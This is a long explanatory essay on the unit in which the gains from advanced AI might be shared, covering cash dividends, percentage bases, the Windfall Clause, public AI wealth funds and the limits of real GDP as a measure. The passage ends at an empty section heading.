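# Choosing the Unit in Which the Gains from Advanced AI Are Divided

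## What choosing a unit means and when it matters

A division of the gains from advanced AI determines who gets how much of the extra wealth and capability that AI systems create. The gains may be divided among states, between companies and governments, or between a government and its citizens. Interest in such arrangements comes from a widespread forecast that AI systems able to do most of the work people now do would raise output enormously, while most of the income would go to whoever owns the systems and the chips that run them. Politicians, AI companies and researchers have responded with plans for cash payments, public investment funds, shared computing capacity and international treaties, but they often mean different things by the same words. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* argues that neither "sharing" nor "benefits" has a settled meaning in this debate.

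The unit of division is what an agreement measures each party's share in, such as dollars, computing capacity or votes. An agreement that states shares as percentages also needs a base, the total to which the percentages apply. A fixed sum needs no base because it does not change with the total. The unit and the base are separate choices. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, the US government pays every adult a dividend in dollars. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the money comes from fees for permits to run robots and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The unit is the dollar and the base is permit fees. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess taxes on robots, compute and tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models). Each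 of these taxes could fund the same cash payment from a different base.

Suppose a leading state, or bloc of states, has 80 of the world's yearly output of 100, and a follower has the other 20. Advanced AI then raises world output fiftyfold, to 5,000, and the leader, which controls the AI, offers the follower 5% of the total. The follower's output rises from 20 to 250, while its share of the world falls from 20% to 5%. The leader's output rises from 80 to 4,750, and its share from 80% to 95%. Some people expect much more than a fiftyfold rise. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, world GDP (the market value of the final goods and services produced in a year) grows about 200-fold during the 2030s alone. The example also simplifies by treating output as one number in constant prices. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that no such number works well once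 the mix of goods changes a great deal.

The same percentage gives a follower different amounts when it is applied to different totals. Five per cent of world output is 250. Five per cent of the gain alone is 245, but a follower that also keeps its original 20 ends up with 265. If the 5% applies instead to the profits of AI companies, and those profits are a tenth of world output, the follower receives 25.

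### A gain in one unit and a loss in another

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "better off", so whether a deal qualifies depends on the unit. The leader's offer is a Pareto improvement in output, since both parties end up with many times what they had, but not in shares of the world total, since the follower loses three quarters of its share. No deal can be a Pareto improvement in shares, because they always add up to 100% and one party's share can rise only if the other's falls.

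The follower gains in output from any offer above 0.4%, because 0.4% of 5,000 is the 20 it already has. It gains in share only from an offer above 20%, which would give it an output of more than 1,000. Any offer between those two figures raises its output but lowers its share. Scholars of international relations speak of absolute gains when a state judges a deal by its own improvement, and of relative gains when it judges the deal by its position against others.

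A smaller share leaves the follower with less of any good whose supply does not grow with output. If the world has 100 fine natural beaches for rent and both parties spend the same fraction of their income on them, the follower can rent about 20 today. After the deal it can rent about 5, although it is more than twelve times richer. Trammell puts the chance that some good in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP growth at around one in three, and his examples include beaches, historical artefacts and certain aspects of governance. The importance of these losses is open to dispute. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that enough abundance weakens the motive to fight over shares.

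Any such judgement also depends on the baseline. The comparison above uses the follower's position today, but that position might improve without a deal. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that AI already spreads through ordinary markets, with people in more than 150 countries downloading open models. If that process alone would bring the follower 400, an agreement that held it to 250 would leave it worse off in output too.

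### The case that the unit does not matter

An economist might reply that all of this concerns how much the follower gets, and that the unit is a detail. Suppose everything trades at a known price. Let *p* be the list of prices and *x* the bundle of things in an offer, so that the offer is worth *p·x*. The recipient can exchange *x* for any bundle *z* that costs no more (*p·z* ≤ *p·x*), so two offers of equal value give it the same choices. If a unit of compute costs 2, the follower should be indifferent between 250 in money, 125 units of compute and company shares with a market value of 250, because it can immediately exchange any of them for the others. On this view, negotiators should settle the amount and pick the unit that is cheapest to administer, which will usually be money.

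In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider households in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. They argue that giving people capital instead of cash needs a special justification, much as giving them food stamps does, because a person with cash can buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or can buy no assets and rely on the next payment. They give three possible justifications: people may save too little or invest badly, a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and concentrated ownership may harm outsiders. The first two matter mainly for how a government passes its share on to its own citizens, but the third also matters for the division between parties.

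The argument is sound as far as its assumptions hold, so anyone who insists on compute or votes instead of money should be able to say which assumption fails. The assumptions can fail in four ways.

### Where that case breaks down

Nobody knows whether AI will multiply output by ten, fifty or two hundred. With today's world output set at 100, a fixed claim to 250 equals a 5% share if output grows fiftyfold but only a 1.25% share if it grows two-hundredfold. Before the outcome is known, the follower could treat the fixed claim and the 5% share as interchangeable only if it could insure, at a known price, against the outcomes in which its claim does badly. The natural sellers of that insurance are the owners of the assets that do well in those outcomes. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models what happens when those owners cannot sell. In the model, investors buy AI stocks partly as protection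 against an explosive AI takeoff that would displace their own consumption, but the protection is incomplete because nobody can trade restricted AI equity. Risk-averse households may then block AI development even where going ahead would be efficient, and government transfers, which are normally wasteful in the model, can become worthwhile. The model is deliberately simple, so it shows a mechanism but doesn't establish how large the effect would be.

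The choice of unit matters when some things are not for sale at any price the follower could pay. Clare and colleagues, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, find that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may do little for a country that wants to build its own AI and have a say in the technology's direction. Leading states increasingly regard AI as a strategic asset and restrict its export. Under such controls, 250 in money is a very different offer from chips worth 250 on the leader's home market. Drafters may sometimes want to ban sales themselves. The LessWrong essay *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes that everyone receive a share of resources in space that they may never sell or pledge as collateral. It cites Russia after the Soviet Union as a warning, because citizens there received shares in state companies, mostly sold them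 cheaply, and saw control pass to a few hands within a decade. The essay concedes that a ban on sales also stops trades that would benefit both sides.

What one party holds can also harm another directly. If each side spends 5% of its output on arms, the follower today has forces worth 1 against the leader's 4. After the deal it has 12.5 against 237.5. More consumption goods do not make up for that, and an offer worth 250 that leaves the leader in sole control of the strongest AI differs from one of equal value that includes a veto over how the leader uses it. Trammell and Ho raise the same worry inside a country, where owners of self-replicating drones could turn wealth into political domination. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies devices on AI chips that could enforce agreed rules, considers a mutual cap on military capabilities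 at roughly today's level and concludes that it could become insufficient if the parties' technology and economic strength diverge widely. Drexler is more hopeful that defence can be made stable between very unequal parties, though he says this conclusion needs further work and grants that the value people place on power over others remains a problem.

Finally, the payer can stop paying. Economists call it a commitment problem when a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal because it will later gain by breaking it. Once the leader has 4,750 and needs little that the follower makes, a yearly transfer of 250 depends on goodwill or outside pressure. If there is a one-in-ten chance before each payment that the leader stops for good, the follower can expect nine payments on average. A power station on the follower's own soil that yields 250 a year carries much less of that risk, so it is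 worth more than the transfer. In a world of two parties, the follower cannot insure against default because only the leader is rich enough to provide the insurance.

Critics of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, raise the same doubt. They fear that a state will stop supporting citizens whose work has lost its value. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Those transfers are weaker evidence about payments between states, because the follower's citizens, unlike pensioners, cannot vote in the leader's elections. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes to discourage default by spreading shares in AI companies around the world. Powerful people in many countries, including the leader,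 would then lose money if a government seized the shares.

### Five tests for a unit

These failures, together with the practical business of running an agreement, suggest five questions to put to any unit.

The unit should keep its value as the economy changes, because an agreement signed before a fiftyfold expansion still has to make sense after it. A fixed sum can become negligible, and so can a percentage if its base stops growing with the economy, for instance because companies learn to book their profits elsewhere.

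The choice of unit depends partly on whether the parties can measure it and check each other's figures. Bank transfers leave records, but compute is harder to count, and claims on distant star systems are harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that every inhabited star system would need its own means of enforcing property rights, because nobody could punish a violation afterwards across such distances.

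Can they split it finely? The leader can offer 5% of a sum of money, or 5.1%. It cannot offer 5% of a veto.

Whether the giver can take a benefit back matters to both sides. A leader that can withdraw a benefit can punish a follower that breaks its side of the bargain, but that power also gives the follower less security. The study of hardware-enabled guarantees describes both arrangements for sharing an AI model. The leader can keep the model under controlled deployment, or copy it to other states' devices in a way that nobody can later undo.

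One test of a unit is whether it matches what the parties want. Clare and colleagues distinguish economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage as motives for sharing. A follower that wants growth may be content with money, while one that fears dependence may turn down a generous transfer of money and insist on chips.

### The candidates

Existing proposals use at least six units, and some combine two.

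- Money: Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed an "AI dividend" of direct payments, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), and Trammell and Ho list Elon Musk, Vinod Khosla and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters of a universal basic income.
- Company shares: Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, announced a June 2026 bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and OpenAI proposed a national fund of its own that April, as Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*, reported.
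- Consumption: Musk now speaks of a "universal high income", which the newsletter writer Weeks describes as a high standard of living for everyone, and supporters of universal basic services would have the state supply food, housing and other needs directly.
- Compute: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate, as TechSpot reported.
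- Energy, land and resources in space: the epilogue of *AI 2040* imagines tradable claims on galaxies, while *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive long enough for anyone to collect.
- Decision rights: the study of hardware-enabled guarantees suggests that blocs of states could each hold the power to disable much of the others' AI compute, and Trammell and Ho rank plans for redistribution by how much control over capital they give to citizens.

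## Money: fixed sums, percentages and company shares

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI pay out in money, which is easy to split and track. Whether the payments hold their value through a fiftyfold expansion of the economy depends on whether the agreement promises a fixed sum, a percentage of some total, or part-ownership of the companies that earn the money.

### A fixed sum and its two losses

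A fixed sum is the easiest promise to check. If the terms specify $12,000 a year, the recipient can see whether the money arrived, and accounting choices can't reduce the amount owed. A fixed sum also protects the recipient if AI raises output less than expected. In the running example, a follower guaranteed 10 a year does better than one with 5% of world output as long as output stays below 200, twice today's level.

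Growth can erode a fixed sum in two ways. Rising prices reduce what it buys, and rising output in money terms reduces its proportion of total output. If *F* is the payment, *P* the price level and *Y* real output, the payment buys *F/P* worth of goods and makes up *F/(P·Y)* of the total. If *Y* grows 700-fold and prices stay the same, the payment buys as much as before, but its proportion of output falls to 1/700 of what it was. A change in prices would alter both quantities by the same factor.

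Suppose a government promises each adult $12,000 a year, and real output then grows 30% a year for 25 years. Real output rises 706-fold (1.3 to the power of 25), if it is still a meaningful number over such a span. With 2% inflation, prices rise 1.64-fold, so the payment buys 61% of what it bought at the start. Output in money terms rises about 1,160-fold (706 × 1.64), so a payment that began as a tenth of output per person ends as less than a ten-thousandth.

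Now suppose the central bank holds growth in total money spending to 5% a year. Spending rises 3.4-fold while the quantity of goods rises 706-fold, so prices fall to 1/208 of their old level. The same $12,000 then buys what $2.5 million buys today. Its proportion of output falls only 3.4-fold, from a tenth to about 3%.

| Monetary policy over the 25 years | What $12,000 buys, compared with today | Fall in its proportion of output |
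|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | 61% | 1,160-fold |
| Stable prices | the same | 706-fold |
| Total spending grows 5% a year | 208 times as much | 3.4-fold |
| Total spending stays constant | 706 times as much | none |

Which loss occurs therefore depends on monetary policy. Pension drafters usually add an adjustment for inflation. Here, that would protect the payment's purchasing power, but its proportion would fall 706-fold under every policy. If the adjustment also worked downwards, a collapse in prices would shrink the payment to $58 a year, and the recipient would gain nothing from the lower prices.

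Between states, this lets the payer's central bank change what the payment is worth, which neither side may have noticed when signing. Say the leader promises the follower a fixed 5 a year in the leader's currency when world output is 100. Output then rises to 5,000, and the leader keeps paying the 5 as promised. If the leader's central bank keeps total spending at 100, the 5 is still 5% of output and buys what 250 buys today. If the bank keeps prices stable, the 5 buys what it buys today but is only 0.1% of output. If prices rise 10% a year for 25 years, the 5 buys 9% of what it buys today.

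### Sharing the gains through falling prices

Some economists would welcome the collapse in prices, at least in a milder form. Central banks in rich countries usually aim for inflation of about 2%, so when productivity rises they have to create extra money to stop prices from falling. George Selgin argued in his 1997 book *Less Than Zero* that they should let prices fall instead. According to the blogger elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, he reasons that the new money enters through credit markets and pushes interest rates too low, so businesses borrow to start projects that later prove unsustainable. Under Selgin's "productivity norm", the central bank keeps total spending steady, and prices drift down as production gets cheaper.

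David Beckworth, a macroeconomist, applies the idea to advanced AI. If real output grew 6% a year and the central bank held spending growth to 4%, prices would fall by about 2% a year, so every dollar would buy more. Incomes would still rise in money terms, so borrowers could keep repaying their debts. Beckworth told elsiejang1 that this is a simpler and more elegant way to share the gains than taxing AI companies and redistributing the proceeds, because it needs no new system to carry it out.

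Selgin cites the period from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell nearly 30% while output and real wages rose. That is a fall of about 1.5% a year, close to Beckworth's scenario but far from the 19% a year in the $12,000 example. If prices fell 19% a year, uninvested cash would gain about 24% a year in purchasing power, so firms would borrow only for projects that returned more than that. An economy growing 30% a year might have many such projects, but no historical case shows how banks or wage contracts would function.

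The proposal also has a gap, as elsiejang1 concedes. Falling prices help people in proportion to what they spend, so someone whose job has disappeared and who has no other income gains nothing. Adding a fixed cash payment would fill that gap, and falling prices would keep the payment from becoming negligible.

Monopoly is harder to assess. A single AI company might charge high prices and keep the productivity gains as profit. This is plausible because competing is so expensive. elsiejang1 cites an estimate that the data centre for a leading training run in 2028 would cost between $152 billion and $304 billion. But if output rises 706-fold while spending rises 3.4-fold, average prices must fall 208-fold whoever owns the companies. Monopoly would do harm by holding output down or by moving income from wages to profits, which would hurt workers far more than people on a fixed payment.

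Falling prices also do not automatically spread the gains to other countries. Households in the leading country hold its currency and benefit at once, but a follower benefits only if it earns or receives that currency, or adopts AI quickly enough for its own prices to fall. The prices of land and other things that AI cannot produce more of would not fall with the rest in either country.

### A percentage, and a percentage of what

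With a percentage, the parties don't need to account for central bank policy, because inflation raises the payment and the total together. They also don't need to forecast growth. Disputes shift to the base, the amount the percentage applies to, because a payer who cannot dispute the percentage can still reduce the payment by shrinking the base.

Competition affects the four usual bases very differently. Suppose that in the world with an output of 5,000, a few AI companies dominate, with revenue of 2,000, profits of 500 and shares trading at 20 times profits. In a second version, rival companies undercut one another until revenue is 1,000 and profits are 50, with the savings going to users. World output is 5,000 in both versions. The follower holds a 5% share of each base in turn.

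| Base of the 5% share | Yearly amount, few dominant companies | Yearly amount, strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| AI company profits | 25 | 2.5 |
| AI company revenue | 100 | 50 |
| AI company shares | 25, on a stake worth 500 | 2.5, on a stake worth 50 |
| World output | 250 | 250 |

Profits are the fairest base for the payer, who owes nothing in a bad year, but they are also the easiest to hide, since a company can reinvest them, book them abroad or run up costs. Even honestly reported profits may be small, because competition can leave AI companies with thin margins while AI transforms the economy. The follower is not necessarily worse off in that case, because its own firms and citizens may be buying the cheap AI. If export controls kept them from buying it, the follower would be worse off, and a share of profits would give it very little of a very large gain.

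Revenue is harder to disguise than profit, because the payer cannot deduct costs from it. But a levy on revenue falls more heavily on companies with low margins. A 5% charge takes a tenth of the profits of a company with a 50% margin and all the profits of one with a 5% margin, which will pass the charge on to its customers if it can. The levy also counts the same value repeatedly when a chipmaker sells to a cloud provider, the cloud provider sells to an AI laboratory, and the laboratory sells to a law firm. Companies in such a chain could pay less by merging.

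World output is the largest and steadiest base, and no company can move it to a subsidiary. But no single body receives it as income, so a government has to promise the money and then raise it through taxes. Payment therefore depends on that government's willingness to tax its own companies and voters. The parties also have to agree on exchange rates, because a country with low prices has a larger share of world output when statisticians adjust for what its money buys locally.

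### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause uses two of these bases at once. It is a contract in which an AI company promises, well before it has such profits, to donate part of any extremely large ones. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI then worked it out in detail. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, offer a schedule that works like income tax brackets, with the brackets set by the company's profits as a proportion of world output. The company donates:

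- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output;
- 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% of the profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of anything above 10%.

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of its profits between 1% and 2%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. In the report's dollar example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, below the 0.1% threshold.

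O'Keefe and colleagues define the brackets as shares of world output because, after rapid growth, a threshold in dollars would eventually apply to ordinary companies. Inflation does not change the ratio, since it raises profits and output alike. They also want the total owed to rise without jumps, because a sudden large increase at a threshold would give companies a reason to stay just below it.

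The schedule yields much less when several companies share the profits. In the running example, profits are 500, a tenth of world output. If one company earns all of it, it owes about 90. If ten companies earn 50 each, they owe 4.5 in total, and if a hundred earn 5 each, they owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues would make companies report profits for the whole group and bind their affiliates, which stops one company from splitting itself up on paper but does not help when real rivals divide the market. They designed the clause for extreme concentration of wealth, and a follower that wants a steady share of the gains in every case needs a different schedule.

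High marginal rates may also discourage investment. A company in the top bracket that expects a 20% return on a new data centre would give up ten percentage points to the clause and five to a 25% corporate tax, if it could not deduct the donation. The remaining 5% is less than most investors require, so the company might not build the centre. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a 50% cap leaves room for investment, and that a company whose profits equal a tenth of world output would face little competition.

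In an earlier paper of the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) point out that companies have a reason to sign because the promise costs little in advance, since a windfall is unlikely for any one company. They put the present value of a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards at $650 million, using a discount rate of about 10%. That is some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (At exactly 10% the figure is nearer $1 billion, which does not change the conclusion.) They use the same reasoning to argue that American company directors may lawfully sign. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the agreement of individual firms, not political majorities, and it can send money across borders, which most taxes do not.

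Signing costs a company little only while the windfall is improbable. As large profits become more likely, the promise becomes more expensive and companies have more reason to refuse, so they are most likely to agree when few people think the clause is needed.

Later work has kept the original clause's goal but moved away from its mechanism. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has researched a design for a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the trust, proposes a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities and widen as the money grew. In *The Missing Institution*, she judges the original clause probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. Her alternatives include taxes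 on AI-driven productivity gains, payments from large companies that automate away much of their workforce, and ownership stakes in the firms most likely to profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had already sketched a version in which a company issues shares to a non-profit once its profits or market value pass a set level.

### Company shares and public funds

A share in a company is a legal claim on part of everything it will ever pay out, so the holder doesn't need to audit each year's profits. The share also has a market price, which managers cannot push down without angering their other shareholders. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that Sanders called stock "far more valuable" than profits, and he is right in the case of a young AI company with large prospects and small earnings.

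Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his one-time tax of half the largest AI companies' stock would create a $7 trillion fund, enough to pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. In the running example, a follower that wanted 250 a year from AI companies with yearly profits of 500 would also need to own half of them.

To pay out 5% a year, the fund might have to sell shares, because many fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 14% after 25 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose fast enough, but citizens would own a shrinking share of the industry. Because the fund would own half the stock, it would also bear half of any fall in the stock's value and pay citizens smaller dividends afterwards. Sanders's office states that companies,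 not the federal government, would bear any losses, but this is true only of the government's budget.

Shares can fail in other ways. A 5% stake becomes 2.5% if the company doubles its share count to raise capital and the fund cannot afford any of the new shares. Yelizarova adds that investors must buy early and guess correctly who will profit, which could be chipmakers, cloud providers or ordinary firms that quietly automate. If governments hand the shares to individuals, people may sell them too soon, as most Russians did in the 1990s. Yelizarova reports that Czechoslovakia got better results from a similar scheme, which she credits to public information campaigns and a more stable economy.

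In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The plan, as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, says the fund could hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI. Spreading the investments means nobody has to guess which layer of the industry will profit. The fund could then pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from, saying only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how best to seed the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and by August the company had awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge them, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

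Altman, the company's chief executive, who now has doubts about cash payments, suggested taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5% of their market value a year, payable in shares. For a company whose shares trade at 20 times its profits, the tax would equal half its annual profits. The company would pay in new shares, so it would keep its cash and the existing owners would bear the cost through dilution. A fund that never sold would own about 22% of each company after ten years and 47% after 25, close to what Sanders would take in one step.

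A much smaller version surfaced in July 2026, in which OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, and a 5% yearly payout from it would give each American about $6. Even a 5% stake in all the companies the Sanders bill covers would pay only a little over $100 each.

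A small stake may benefit the companies more than the public. Axios notes that it would give the government its own interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. Larger stakes would deepen the conflict between the government's roles as regulator and owner, and would also raise the question of who votes the shares.

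All these American funds would divide the leader's gains among its own citizens. A follower state would receive nothing from them unless it held shares itself.

### What Alaska's dividend suggests

Altman modeled the July proposal on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. Supporters of public wealth funds often cite the program because it has lasted for decades and is popular.

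The dividend from Alaska's Permanent Fund has held its value poorly. The first payment was $1,000, and the 2025 payment was reportedly the same, the lowest ever after inflation. American consumer prices more than tripled in between. State law sets the payment by a formula based on the fund's investment earnings, not as a fixed sum, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's amount, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Since then legislators have decided each year how much to pay, with schools and other services competing for the same money.

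Yelizarova explains the weakness in legal terms. Alaskans do not own the fund, and the dividend rests on a statute, so the state can reduce or suspend it in a budget crisis. She contrasts it with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 in casino revenue twice a year. Tribal law protects those payments as an entitlement, and a trust holds children's shares until they reach adulthood. Two cases cannot prove that the legal form makes the difference, since casino income and oil income have also changed differently over time. But Alaska shows that tying a payment to a growing base protects recipients only while the state chooses to keep applying the formula.

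## How GDP records gains from advanced AI, and what it misses

World output is the base that a payer finds hardest to shrink, but it has to be measured. Statisticians measure it with GDP, which they publish in two forms. Nominal GDP values output at that year's prices. Real GDP removes changes in prices, so it should rise only when people get more or better goods. Forecasts of an AI boom are nearly always forecasts of real GDP, as is the fiftyfold rise in the running example. Over a change that large, growth in real GDP can greatly understate or overstate how much people's lives improve.

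### How statisticians build real GDP

In a 2002 piece for the San Francisco Fed, economist Charles Jones imagines an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. Every year the economy makes 10% more computers and the same number of oranges. How fast is it growing?

Until the mid-1990s, American statisticians valued each year's output at the prices of one fixed year. Computers keep getting cheaper, so this method counts them at an old, high price. If people always spent half their money on oranges and half on computers, and computer output grew 10% a year, measured growth would rise towards 10% and oranges would almost disappear from the total. US growth in 1998 was 6.6% by the old method and just under 4% by the one that replaced it.

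The newer method, chain weighting, updates the weights every year. Real growth is the average of each good's growth, weighted by its share of spending:

*g* = Σ *σᵢgᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i*, and *σᵢ* is the share of all spending that goes to it. The computer economy grows at ½ × 10% + ½ × 0%, or 5%.

GDP data come in yearly or quarterly steps, so statisticians need a rule for prices that change between steps. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, gives its formula in *Estimating Methods*. It calculates the ratio of the later year's output to the earlier year's, once at each year's prices, then multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. Suppose 50 computers and 50 oranges sell for $1 each, and a year later 55 computers sell for 91 cents each, while the number and price of oranges stay the same. Growth is 5% at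 the old prices and 4.8% at the new ones, so the official figure would be about 4.9%. Multiplying the yearly ratios together gives the long-run series.

The chained figures for the parts of an economy do not add up to the chained total. After 15 years, "real" computer output in Jones's example economy exceeds real GDP, even though people still spend half their money on oranges. Jones recommends using nominal figures for shares, because a share of nominal GDP always lies between 0 and 100%.

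### When a rise in real GDP means people are better off

Real GDP growth equals growth in welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people don't change how they divide their spending as they get richer. A rich person with homothetic preferences buys the same goods as a poor one, in the same proportions but larger amounts.

To prove this, let *U* be a measure of satisfaction that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles, and let *Uᵢ* be the extra satisfaction from one more unit of good *i*. Consumers buy each good until its price is proportional to *Uᵢ*, so its share of spending is *σᵢ* = *Uᵢxᵢ* / Σ*Uⱼxⱼ*, where *xᵢ* is the quantity they buy. Because *U* doubles when everything doubles, Σ*Uⱼxⱼ* equals *U*. The growth formula then becomes *g* = Σ*Uᵢxᵢgᵢ* / *U*, which is the growth rate of *U*. Since *U* depends only on what people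 consume now, the order in which quantities change doesn't affect total growth. If one good adds 1% to GDP this year and another adds 2% next year, the total is about 3%, and it would be the same in the reverse order.

Nobody has preferences like these. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Without the two conditions, better data cannot fix real GDP, because there is no single quantity to estimate.

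### The invention of string quartets

In an example from Trammell, real GDP growth falls even though everyone becomes better off. An economy makes only food, and its output grows 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. The supply of food keeps growing 5% a year, while the number of performances grows 1%. People eat as much as they would have anyway and also hear music, but real GDP growth falls because it is now an average of 5% and 1%.

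In Trammell's example, the satisfaction anyone can get from a single good is limited. As people approach the limit for food, they will pay less and less for another meal. The price of food falls faster than its quantity rises, so food's share of spending shrinks. GDP growth is 3% when quartets take half of all spending and 1.4% when they take 90%, and over time it falls to 1%. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, reach the same result in a version where workers move from farming to music. The gap between the two worlds' GDP grows without limit, and life is better in the world with less GDP.

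If people then lose the quartets, real GDP can only fall further. It ends up lower than if the economy had never had music, even though people have exactly the same food.

In a simplified version, satisfaction is ln *f* + *s*, where *f* is the quantity of food and *s* the number of quartets, starting from *f* = 1 and *s* = 0. Food then always takes 1/(1 + *s*) of spending. The number of quartets rises quickly from 0 to 9, which multiplies real GDP by ten and leaves food with a tenth of spending. Over the next 50 years food grows 5% a year and ends up 11.5 times as plentiful, but because its share of spending is so small, this adds only about half a per cent a year to GDP, or 28% in all. When the quartets disappear, GDP falls to a tenth of its level, which cancels the jump at the start. Real GDP has therefore risen 28% over the whole period, while in an economy with the same food growth that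 never had quartets it has risen 11.5-fold. Both economies end with the same food and no quartets, but their GDP figures differ ninefold.

GDP is still a good guide to which countries are richer today, because at any one time the country with more GDP can usually afford more of the goods that exist. Trammell's warning is about comparing possible futures, as a party does when it decides whether to sign an agreement.

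### Full automation followed by slow growth

Trammell applies the same reasoning to AI in an earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), which shows how measured growth could fall even as AI speeds up production. In the example, an economy makes one good, and output grows 2% a year. AI then automates production and makes a new good possible. For 14 years, the economy's capacity to make either good grows 30% a year. People have enough of the old good that they would rather have more of the new one, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good, which ends up with 66 of every 67 dollars spent. Production of the old good then starts to double every year, while production of the new one stops growing. Because the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, measured growth is 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5%, which is less than before AI. Without the new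 good, growth would have gone from 2% to 30% to 100%.

This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. People usually cite Baumol to argue that growth will stay slow if automation is even slightly incomplete, but Trammell's example assumes complete automation. In a reply to the post, Jess Riedel argued that the result comes almost entirely from the shape of the satisfaction function and requires neither automation nor new goods. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide, and expects advanced AI to speed up real GDP growth so long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy. On either view, how fast GDP grows will depend on what people want next as well as on what machines can make.

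### Goods that become free

In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The goods become free one after another. A good that will become free in *i* units of time costs *i* per copy, so it gets cheaper as that time approaches. The satisfaction from *x* copies of any one good is 1 − e^(−*x*), which can never exceed 1. With a fixed budget of ¼, people take all they want of the free goods, buy −ln *i* copies of each good that will become free in less than one unit of time, and buy none of the others.

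Multiplying price by quantity and dividing by the budget gives each good's weight in spending, −4*i* ln *i*. The quantity people buy grows at the rate 1/(−*i* ln *i*). The two terms cancel, so every good contributes the same amount, 4, to the weighted average. Growth is 400% per unit of time for ever. The unit is arbitrary. If it is a century, the economy grows 4% a year:

| Years until the good is free | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Yearly growth in quantity | Weight × growth |
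|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.38 | 10.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.39 | 2.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 4.3% | 4% |

Everything people pay for at the start of a century could be free by the end without any statistic showing a boom. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) builds a formal model in which a steady flow of new goods produces stable GDP growth. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety*, a LessWrong post, finds the same pattern but leaves open whether it explains much of the past century's growth.

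### Faults that statisticians can repair

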